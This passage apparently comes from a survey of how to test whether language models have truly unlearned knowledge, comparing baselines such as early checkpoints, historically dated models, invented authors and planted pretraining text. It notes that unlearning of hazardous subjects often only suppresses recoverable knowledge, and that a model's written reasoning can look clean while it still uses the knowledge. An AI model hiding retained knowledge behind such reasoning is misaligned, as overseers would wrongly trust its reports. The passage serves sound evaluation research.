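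With real books, unlearning with distant checkpoints went too far. One test uses a model's predictions to judge whether it was trained on a given text. On the forgotten books, the original model scored 1.00 and the ideal model scored 0.45. After unlearning, the score was 0.37 with the nearest checkpoint but 0.14 with the one from 500 billion tokens. A score so far below the ideal model's could itself reveal which books someone had tried to remove.

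Rezaei and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles continued training. They taught a Llama model with a billion weights about the invented authors, then trained it on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. For the authors to be forgotten, the share of answers that came closest to the truth fell from 95% to 52%, compared with 17% for the ideal model. The web text weakened the knowledge, but much of it still showed in direct answers. The share of acceptable answers about the other authors, who were also absent from the web text, fell from 98% to 66%.

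Subtracting a forget vector from this model lowered the 52% to 17% when the checkpoint came from just before the model learned the authors. The forget-quality test could then no longer distinguish the result from the ideal model (p = 0.70), but it easily could when the checkpoint came from after the model had learned the authors (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). When the model was trained on the authors both before and after the web text, only checkpoints from before the first exposure passed the test. If a subject appears throughout pretraining, there may be no checkpoint that predates it and has learned enough language to be useful. Rezaei and colleagues did not run relearning tests, so even their best results do not rule out suppression.

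## Models whose training data ends before the subject existed

If a model's training data ends before an event, the model cannot have learned the outcome, even if nobody filtered the data. For example, a model with a knowledge cutoff at the end of 2019 was trained on no document that reports who won the 2024 US presidential election. An early checkpoint, by contrast, is ignorant of a subject only if the developer happened to add that subject late in training. Models with many different cutoffs already exist, so a researcher trying to remove a recent event from a model may find an ignorant baseline without having to train one.

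A training cutoff before an event keeps the outcome out of a model's training data, but not what people wrote in advance. Text from before an election, for example, names the candidates and reports the polls. For this reason, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting ability, discards any question that was already open at a model's cutoff. Old text can also look modern. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected Polish publications from 1800 to 1918 and found the word for telephone in 72,719 of about 298,000 documents. Agitators of 1905 to 1907 used the name of the later communist state, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. A careless tester could mistake a model's familiarity with such words for knowledge of later events.

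Virology has no exact start date. Biologists identified the first viruses in the 1890s, so the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff probably includes something about them. An 1890 cutoff would also exclude most of modern chemistry and genetics, and that alone would make the model slow to learn virology. A cutoff date works better for a recent part of the subject. A model trained on text up to 2018 has no data on the virus that causes COVID-19, but its data covers other coronaviruses, so it can still answer some questions about COVID-19.

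Even when the goal is to remove knowledge of a period of time, its dates don't fully define what to remove. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) points out that in a model that forecasts prices, one day's price is also part of the averages computed for later days, and may have influenced the developer's choice of settings. Text has a similar problem, because articles from 2025 retell the events of 2024. To be sure that a model is ignorant of 2024, a developer has to leave out all text written from the start of 2024 onward.

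### How far to trust a stated cutoff

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, since the weights of most models do not change after release. Even then, the developer's system prompt can include later news.

A model's reliable knowledge can also end before its declared cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with a declared cutoff in mid-2024, and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. A researcher who tested it on an event from early 2024 might wrongly conclude that continued training had removed knowledge the model never reliably had.

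Direct questions can miss recent knowledge that a model has. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, and most of those that knew about it still gave the old administrative units unless the question mentioned the reform. A less direct method is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the model's loss on a text, across dated versions of the same material. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies this method to monthly versions of Wikipedia articles and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the effective cutoff.

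### Simulated and true ignorance

Training a leading model with an early cutoff would be expensive, and Merchant and Levy (2025) add in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that there may not be enough old text to do it. Forecasting researchers have therefore tried telling models to use only what people knew before a certain date, then treating the models' answers about later events as genuine forecasts.

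Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared this simulated ignorance with true ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus (one passage of the paper counts 470). The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, and the answers to 276 after the latest. Each model gave a probability p that the event would happen, and the researchers calculated its Brier score:

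$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. If they could set aside what they knew, telling them to do so would have made them equally bad at both. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction would get about 0.5 on the gap-closed score described earlier, even though a prompt doesn't change the weights and so cannot remove any knowledge.

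The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. One question asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was supposed to use no information from after the start of that year, gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application.

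Most leaks were less obvious. Li and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning and checked it for information from after the pretended cutoff. The reasoning stayed within the cutoff in 98.8% of cases for models trained specifically to reason and 98.2% for the others. However, the models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap between their scores on older and newer questions (0.097 compared with 0.067). Reading a treated model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether it still has the knowledge.

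To test whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. That period fell after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. Question difficulty cannot explain the difference, because both models answered the same questions. DeepSeek was not a better forecaster in general, because it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have known. DeepSeek was thus 0.02 worse when both models were ignorant and about 0.07 better when only GPT-5.1 was, which suggests that knowing the period improved its score by about 0.09.

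Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as January 2025 in this comparison but as December 2024 in their list of models. If December is right, DeepSeek's training data also lacked some of the outcomes, and the comparison understates the benefit of knowing them. Two other checks support the same conclusion. Each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff, and human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

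Better prompts make a model more likely to answer as if it lacked later knowledge, but not reliably enough. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model with 70 billion weights whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to assume a cutoff no later than the event. With a plain instruction, the model gave the required "no" 72% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when it first had to restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. The same technique succeeded only 59% of the time on questions where a later event merely influenced the answer.

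Merchant and Levy's alternative is to adjust the large model's output with two small models. They train one small model on text from after the chosen date and the other on text from before it. Each model produces a score for every possible next token, and they combine the scores as follows:

$$\text{adjusted} = \text{large} + \alpha\,(\text{small}_{\text{before}} - \text{small}_{\text{after}})$$

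The number α controls the strength of the adjustment, which lowers the probability of tokens that are likely only because of the later text. This may be enough for testing a trading strategy, but it leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so the adjusted model cannot replace an ignorant baseline in a relearning test.

When a model's training data contains nothing about an outcome, its forecasts are close to useless unless it gets fresh information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.24 without leaked information and 0.108 when its search results contained the outcome (lower is better). In *ForecastGym* (2026), no model without access to live evidence beat a constant forecast of 50%. One of these models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was released after every question had been settled, but its forecasts showed no sign that it had been trained on the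 answers, so a late release date does not prove that a model's training data covers an event.

### Language models from another century

Historical language models are trained only on text written before a distant date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Because old text is scarce, they made about 2.6 passes through this dataset during training.

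They first tested the cutoff with surprisal, which is text loss added up over a passage. They measured TypewriterLM's surprisal on Wikipedia descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, with the date of each event included. It averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Surprisal began to rise for events shortly before 1913, whereas a modern Llama model's stayed flat, falling slightly towards the present.

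High surprisal shows that text is unfamiliar to a model, but the model may still know some later facts. Luo and colleagues therefore asked directly about 1,744 of the events, choosing ones that a modern model could answer questions about. A correct answer had to give the right year and a detail not in the question. After being trained to follow instructions, TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of the 576 events before its cutoff and 0.1% of the 1,168 events after it.

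The first figure makes the second weaker evidence of ignorance, because a model that can recall only 6% of what it has probably read about will also fail to recall most of anything that leaked into its training text. The test format also affects the scores. Before instruction training, TypewriterLM answered only 0.9% of the earlier questions correctly. For Talkie-1930, a model of 13 billion weights trained on text up to the end of 1930, instruction training raised that share from 2.9% to 34.5%.

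These models are also weaker overall than modern ones. The table shows accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Weights | Text ends | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
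| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Some of the difference comes from the language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions with older settings and prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell to 41.2% and Qwen's to 54.0%. Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from about 30 points to 14.

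Poor transcription also holds historical models back. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that training on pages transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. A model trained on poor transcriptions would probably also learn slowly in a relearning test, which would make it an unfair baseline.

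### How later text gets in

Despite its cutoff, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws. A model with a 1930 cutoff might conceivably produce his name, because Roosevelt was already governor of New York, but it could not produce the laws. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They had used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but some got through. Such leakage typically comes from modern books with wrong catalogue dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

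In Luo and colleagues' recall test, the same model gave no fully correct answer about any of the 1,025 events after its cutoff. A recall test can therefore miss leakage that a few well-chosen questions reveal.

Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to serials. Library catalogues often date a serial's volumes by the year the series began, so a volume that described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter because its series began in 1882. An early version of the model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a congressional journal that began in 1789.

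The date on which a crawler downloaded a web page is a safer guide, because it can be later than the date the page was written but never earlier. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted pages by download date in *DatedGPT*. A page downloaded in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, but it cannot have been written in 2016.

Instruction training can also cause leakage, since developers often use modern models to write or judge the example answers. Luo and colleagues restricted their example answers to words from the historical source text plus a short list of function words. Yan and colleagues did much the same with web pages.

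### Relative surprisal

A rise in surprisal after a cutoff is ambiguous, because text about later years may be harder for every model. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, addresses this by dividing one model's surprisal by another's. Lüshi-1840 is a model of 983 million weights trained on 12,262 classical Chinese books, selected because their authors appeared to have written them before 1840. For a set of passages S, the relative surprisal of model M is

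$$r_M(S) = \frac{h_M(S)}{h_R(S)}$$

where h is a model's total surprisal in bits divided by the number of characters, and R is a modern reference model. If a passage is simply difficult, both numbers rise and the ratio changes little.

Liu measured relative surprisal on the official year-by-year annals of the Qing dynasty, which historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. For events up to 1820, Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal was 0.958, so it predicted the text slightly better than the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B. For events after 1840, it was 1.326. The ratio of the later figure to the earlier one was 1.38 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44), compared with about 1.00 for four modern general-purpose models.

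That contrast does not show that the cutoff caused the rise, because other models trained on old Chinese text also had ratios above 1. One had a ratio of 1.09 even though its training text included the annals. Liu therefore trained smaller models of 294 million weights with the same design and training schedule. One used the books from before 1840, and another used those books plus 2.7% more text from later court records and other works. The first had a ratio of 1.33 and the second 1.16, so a small amount of later text removed about half of the excess over 1. The two models predicted descriptions of every decade up to the 1810s about equally well and diverged from the 1820s, where the added records began. Training the first model again gave almost the same ratio.

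Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal rose gradually, with no jump at 1840, from 0.95 for the 1790s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the dynasty. The court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820, because officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. The model's knowledge ends closer to 1820 than 1840, so a researcher who relied on the date in its name would choose some of the wrong events for a test.

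Surprisal also depends on familiarity with a style. Liu trained a third small model without any books labelled as Qing. For events after 1840, its surprisal was 17% higher than that of the model trained on books up to 1840, although neither model's training data covered those years. The Qing books had made the model that had them better at predicting how Qing officials wrote. If a treated model had the same advantage over its baseline, a researcher could easily mistake it for surviving knowledge of the events.

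Liu's first attempt at the corpus badly misdated some books. It assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model was asked to continue a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840. It favoured the next reign name, whereas the corrected model did not.

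The corrected corpus still contains some later text. Liu searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not checked for, and found at least four books that may date from after 1840, as well as a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of the tests on the model detected this contamination. The four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, too little to have a noticeable effect on the model's general ignorance of the period. An ignorant baseline therefore needs an audit of its training text as well as tests of its behaviour, though even the two together can miss small amounts of later text.

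### Choosing and checking a dated baseline

A historical model is a poor baseline for a modern treated model, even if the two are the same size. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web text. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models with questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Talkie chose the right words to fill a gap 39.5% of the time, and its twin did so 18.2% of the time. Each model looks more capable on text from its own era, so the baseline's training text should end before the event but as close to it as possible.

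The twelve models in *DatedGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, are closer to what a researcher needs. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on company news starts to rise at each model's cutoff. General scores are similar, but the average improves slightly with later cutoffs, from 39.4 to 41.8, so comparisons are fairest between models from neighbouring years. The models' small size limits what researchers can infer from them about larger models, for the reasons given earlier.

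Suppose a researcher wants to know whether continued training can remove a model's knowledge of an event from late 2022. The treated model is first trained on text up to 2023, and a baseline model of the same design is trained on text up to 2021. Both then continue training on the same recent text, filtered to remove mentions of the event. This brings the baseline up to date on everything else, but both models will see any mention the filter misses.

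A relearning test can then include a control event from after both models' training text ends. If the treated model needs 4 million tokens to learn about the 2022 event and the baseline needs 10 million, the relearning ratio is 0.4. If the treated model needs 8 million tokens for the control event and the baseline needs 10 million, the ratio is 0.8. Since neither model has seen the control event, this means the treated model learns somewhat faster in general. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives a corrected ratio of 0.5, which still suggests stored knowledge. The control event should resemble the 2022 event in kind and in how much people wrote about it.

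A baseline model must also recall facts from before its cutoff. Liu tested this by asking models to match historical people with their courtesy names, the formal names that educated Chinese people took as adults. With four options, Lüshi-1840 got 82% right for people who died before 1800 and 35% for people born from 1840 on. Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model, got 73% and 66%. Because Lüshi-1840 outscored Qwen2.5-7B on the earlier group, its low score on the later one suggests missing knowledge rather than an inability to do the task. The models in *DatedGPT* score about 25% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, whatever their cutoff. Guessing would give the same score, so MMLU can't show what knowledge their cutoffs excluded.

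Kocur ran a similar check using loss on text, which also works for models too weak to answer questions. A Polish model with 349 million weights, trained on text up to 1918, needed 0.89 bits per byte to predict words from its own period, while a larger modern model needed 1.39. For later words, the historical model needed 3.95 and the modern one 1.26. A model that was simply weaker would have done worse on both sets of words. A smaller historical model, with 107 million weights, showed the same pattern against a modern model of similar size. The larger historical model's loss was just as high on later words that the filter had never used.

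Kocur's model also shows what genuine ignorance can sound like. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. Asked when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and described a union between dynasties.

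## Invented facts and planted text

Even when researchers date their training text carefully, it can include a few later documents. Invented facts avoid this problem. If someone makes up a novelist today, with a birthplace, a genre and a literary prize, no existing model has been trained on text about her. Researchers can teach her biography to one model and withhold it from an otherwise identical one, which is then certain not to know about her. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAME* that without such a guarantee, nobody can tell whether a model has forgotten a fact or never learned it.

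### Invented authors

TOFU, the benchmark behind the forget-quality test described earlier, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and answers, then trained two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on them. For the ignorant baseline, they repeated this training without the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, so only a short final stage of training has to run twice. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses such a baseline, treating it as an approximation of the ideal result of unlearning.

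An ignorant model scores well above zero on TOFU. One of the benchmark's measures is the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. Before training on TOFU's invented authors, Llama scored 0.36 and Phi 0.44; afterwards they scored 0.98 and 0.87. The answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a model can match some of the words without knowing the answer. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. A model that uses the expected sentence but guesses "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" still gets eight of the ten words right. A treated model that scored 0.1 would be doing worse than an ignorant one.

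Invented facts can also be predictable. In a trial set of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could learn these patterns from some authors and use them to guess facts about others. Maini and colleagues therefore chose many of the attributes in advance and used words from real book titles. Even so, *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that information leaking through GPT-4's text may prevent a treated model from matching the ignorant model perfectly.

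*FAME* contains 1,000 invented actors and directors in five languages and takes more of its details from outside the language model. Birthplaces come from lists of real cities and telephone numbers from a random number generator. An ignorant model will sometimes guess an Italian actor's birthplace correctly but almost never a telephone number, so the telephone numbers are a cleaner test of whether a model has kept what it learned.

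TOFU and *FAME* are both limited as guides to continued training because models learn about the invented people after pretraining. Knowledge learned in a short final stage may be easier to remove than knowledge learned during pretraining.

### Passages planted during pretraining

*Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, moves the experiment into pretraining. The researchers trained "standard" models on ordinary English text and "perturbed" models on the same text with passages planted in it. The eight main models are a standard and a perturbed version for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights) and amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

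The planted passages include biographies of invented people, extracts from real books, and questions from standard tests. To plant a passage, the researchers picked a random stretch of training text, inserted the passage between two documents and trimmed the stretch to its original length. They also removed from the ordinary text 7,540 documents that matched planted passages. Otherwise, the standard models would have been trained on some of the same material.

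The number of copies of each passage was chosen at random from 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The copies together made up only 0.016% of the larger training set, and the perturbed models did no worse on general tests. The passages with zero copies provide a second ignorant baseline, within the perturbed model. Because they were selected at random, they should be about as easy to predict, on average, as the planted passages would have been if they had not been planted. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups in one model, which avoids differences between training runs.

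Wei and colleagues used the largest perturbed model to test three unlearning methods: RMU, representation rerouting (the technique behind circuit breaking, described earlier) and SatImp. They tried to remove half of the biographies and book extracts that the model had been trained on 256 times, and kept the other half to check for damage. Ideally, the treated model would perform like its standard counterpart on the half targeted for removal and like the untreated perturbed model on everything else.

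None of the three methods achieved this. Each brought the model closer to its twin on the passages to be removed, but also made it worse on the passages it should have kept. SatImp came closest to the ideal. During unlearning, the methods had used WikiText as an example of what to preserve. When they used the passages to be kept instead, the general pattern stayed the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

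Without the kept passages, general damage to the model's memory for biographies could have been mistaken for precise forgetting. The comparison used only direct tests, so even a perfect match with the twin would not have ruled out suppression.

The *Hubble* models mentioned earlier, whose training data included the planted passages for only part of the run, come closer to continued training. They have 1 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the tests detected no memory of them in the finished model. That model had in effect received 75 billion tokens of continued training without the passages, three times the amount that came before. This is encouraging, but continued training is usually much shorter, and these tests were also direct. The standard twin is public, so anyone can check whether the model with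 early exposure relearns the passages faster than the twin learns them.

### Testing facts that nobody retaught

Zheng and colleagues, as described earlier, retrained a model on some facts about invented people and tested it on others. Deeb and Roger take the same approach to unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their test works as follows:

1. Collect facts that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
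2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing.
4. Retrain the model on T, then ask about V.

Suppose the facts are the birth years of people with randomly generated names. If unlearning has only taught the model to withhold birth years, retraining on T may undo that habit, and the model will then give the birth years in V as well. If the birth years are no longer in the weights, retraining on T cannot restore those in V.

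Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the model that learned it, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has completely removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Aidan Li, one of their invented people, was randomly assigned the birth year 1965. If it had been 1958, complete removal would leave the same weights, apart from the usual randomness of training.

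This makes chance the right baseline. If neither the treated weights nor the facts in T contain any information about the answers in V, no method of questioning or retraining can do better on average than guessing, which gives 25% accuracy with four options. The usual comparison model of equal ability is also unnecessary, because skill in reading or reasoning doesn't help a model guess a random birth year.

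Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. They then retrained the models on 628 facts and tested them on a set V of 157 facts. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

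For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. This included the years of historical events, exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. For the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a short extra stage of training, the rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

A recovery rate below 35% may mean that almost no knowledge came back, because the rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 95%, a model that only guessed would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 26%.

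The researchers also checked whether the birth years were independent by giving the same retraining to a Llama model that had never learned any of them. Its best score across several runs was 31.2%. This is consistent with guessing, which would score between about 18% and 32% on 157 questions in 95% of cases, and picking the best of several runs raises the score. If the original model scored 95%, 31.2% would be a recovery rate of 33%, so the two methods with rates below 35% left the model looking about as ignorant as one that had never learned the birth years.

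Such a result means little unless the test can find hidden knowledge. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden birth years. They taught it the facts by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The facts had to remain in the frozen layers, although accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on V to 83%.

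The test could miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different way, because retraining on T would not recover the facts in V. A score at chance is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it was suppressed.

Small flaws in the invented data can also change the result. An early version of the birthday set accidentally included several people with the same name and different birth years. With that version, retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

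### When training on some facts helps with others

Chance is the wrong baseline if learning the facts in T helps a model answer questions about those in V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can happen even with invented people. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per invented author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model's original training data could not have included these authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

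Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the data that carry over from one author to another. GPT-4 could have produced such patterns, for example by writing correct answers in a slightly different style from wrong ones. Practice with multiple-choice questions may also have helped. And since each author has ten questions, the model may have been trained on some authors who also appeared in the test, unless the researchers kept each author's questions together. Any of these effects would improve the score of a model that had never learned the tested facts, and someone using chance as the baseline would conclude that the facts had been hidden in the model.

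Deeb and Roger's untaught model did not improve in this way, probably because nothing connects one random birth year with another. TOFU's invented authors, by contrast, have whole biographies, written by one language model in one style. In *Hubble*, models that had read planted test questions during pretraining hardly improved on other questions from the same tests, apart from small gains on two tests, and they did worse on a third. The amount of spillover seems to depend on the facts, the format and the type of training, so researchers have to measure it each time.

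The control they need is the same retraining applied to a twin that never learned the facts. Researchers can then combine the three scores after retraining, much as in the gap-closed score:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{treated} - \text{untaught}}{\text{original} - \text{untaught}}$$

Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 90% on the held-out questions, the treated model 45% and the untaught twin 40%. With the twin's score as the baseline, the treated model has recovered 10% of the knowledge. Using chance performance (25%) as the baseline would raise that figure to 31%, because it would count spillover as recovered knowledge.

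The twin needs the same training on the test material as the treated model, except for the facts to be removed. Phi-1.5 straight after pretraining would be a poor twin for a model treated on TOFU, because the treated model was trained on thousands of TOFU questions and Phi-1.5 was not. Maini and colleagues' ignorant baseline is better because it was trained on all the TOFU authors except those to be forgotten.

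When a model has learned real facts in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, there is usually no matching model that was never taught them. Deeb and Roger chose facts that seem largely unrelated, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980 and the accession of Juan Carlos I of Spain in 1975. Spillover could still account for part of the recovery, since a model with a general sense of twentieth-century history can rule out some wrong years. But spillover is unlikely to explain why accuracy returned almost to its original level with every method.

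### Invented authors as a standard of not knowing

Invented people can also help researchers study a model's internal activity when it lacks knowledge. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares questions about Harry Potter, which most models know something about, with questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom models cannot know about. The researchers look for a difference in internal activity that does not depend on the models' answers.

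For each question and its answer, they make an anonymous copy in which other names replace the real ones. Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden, and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They run both versions through the model and record the activity at one layer, averaged over all the tokens. This gives a list of numbers, or vector, for each version. The difference between them is

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

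where h is the activity, q is the original and a is the anonymous copy. The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts have in common, such as grammar, and leaves the effect of the names.

The researchers divide the differences into ten random batches, average each batch, and scale each average to length 1. If the model knows a subject, they expect these averages to point in similar directions. Their best measure of how far the directions disagree is

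$$\text{fragmentation} = 1 - \text{mean}_{b \neq c}\,(\hat d_b \cdot \hat d_c)^2$$

Here d̂<sub>b</sub> and d̂<sub>c</sub> are the directions of two batches. The score is 0 if all the directions lie along one line and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other.

The score was higher for the invented authors in all ten models tested, by an average of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is very large, but Peleg and colleagues measured it at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart. At layer 18, the average gap across the ten models was about 0.26, and two of the Qwen2.5 models had higher scores for Harry Potter. In a further test on nine models, the researchers always used the layer four fifths of the way through the model. The two groups still differed significantly, but the standardised difference was 1.65, compared with 21.5 at the best layer.

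This contrast may not be fair. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, so the researchers remove the same few names again and again when they make the anonymous copies. The 100 TOFU questions are a random sample from 200 authors, so the names change from question to question. The differences might scatter for that reason alone, even in a model that knew every author well. Measuring a model before and after it learns the TOFU authors would be a simple check. If the score stayed high after the model learned them, it would not be measuring ignorance.

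The contrast also mixes knowledge of facts with familiarity. The ten models answered the Harry Potter questions correctly only 4% to 32% of the time. Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, yet at layer 18 it also had the lowest fragmentation score for Harry Potter, which should indicate the firmest knowledge. The measure may therefore reflect how often a model has seen the names, whether or not it can recall the plot.

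After successful continued training on text without virology, a model might have lost the facts but still recognise the names of common viruses. A filtered model could recognise them too, since some also appear in ordinary news stories. TOFU shows how a model responds to invented people it has never heard of, which is a stricter kind of ignorance than removal requires.

Peleg and colleagues applied their measures to models after unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and the correct ones to zero but left two of the measures almost unchanged, which fits the idea that the knowledge was suppressed. Across 44 or 45 treated models, more fragmented models tended to recover less knowledge when the researchers put example questions and answers in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51 for one version of the score). But for two other ways of recovering knowledge,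 related measures of scatter correlated positively with success (+0.45 and +0.48), so a more scattered model is not always closer to ignorance.

Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because they considered it too expensive to train a model from scratch without the subject. For planted text, such models already exist. Researchers could ask the standard and perturbed *Hubble* models the same questions about the same invented people, so any difference in fragmentation would come from exposure to text about those people, not from fame or the choice of questions.

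### From planted facts to a whole subject

Tests on invented facts probably make removal look easier than it is when the model learned those facts in a short final stage of training. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two of the methods that removed most of the invented birth years only hid knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. The two kinds of facts also differed in content, and the researchers tried only one set of invented facts, so when the model learned the facts may not fully explain the difference. They still recommend testing unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining.

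Planting the facts during pretraining, as in *Hubble*, solves that problem but leaves others. Most of the planted passages were exact copies, whereas real training data describe a virus in many different wordings. Wei and colleagues also trained models on varied paraphrases of the biographies. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-weight model trained on frequently repeated paraphrases recalled more personal details than the one trained on exact copies. A treatment that removes a memorised passage may therefore be less effective on knowledge that many different prompts can elicit.

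The facts of a real subject also support each other. A model that has lost the fact of how one coronavirus enters a cell may infer it from its remaining knowledge of related viruses. Independent birth years can't be inferred from each other, so a method only has to erase the fact itself. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover broad abilities such as programming, because nobody can divide programming into two unrelated halves.

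A better stand-in for virology would be an invented subject with consistent rules, such as a family of imaginary viruses whose structure determines how they spread. Researchers could describe it in thousands of varied documents and add them to the pretraining text of one model but not its otherwise identical twin. They could then continue training without those documents, teach both models about half of the imaginary viruses, and test them on the rest. The twin's score would be a better baseline than chance, because even the twin could learn the general rules from the first half and apply them to the second. Any advantage the first model had over the twin would point to knowledge it had kept.

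## Chance performance on tests

Researchers often treat chance accuracy, which is 25% on questions with four options, as a baseline for ignorance. It requires no pretraining runs, whereas planting an invented subject in one model and withholding it from a twin requires two. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy on WMDP-Bio as more successful forgetting and gives 25% as the chance level. *ICCU* (2026) presents a prompt-based method that, by design, pushes expected accuracy on the targeted questions towards 25%.

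### When an ignorant model scores at chance

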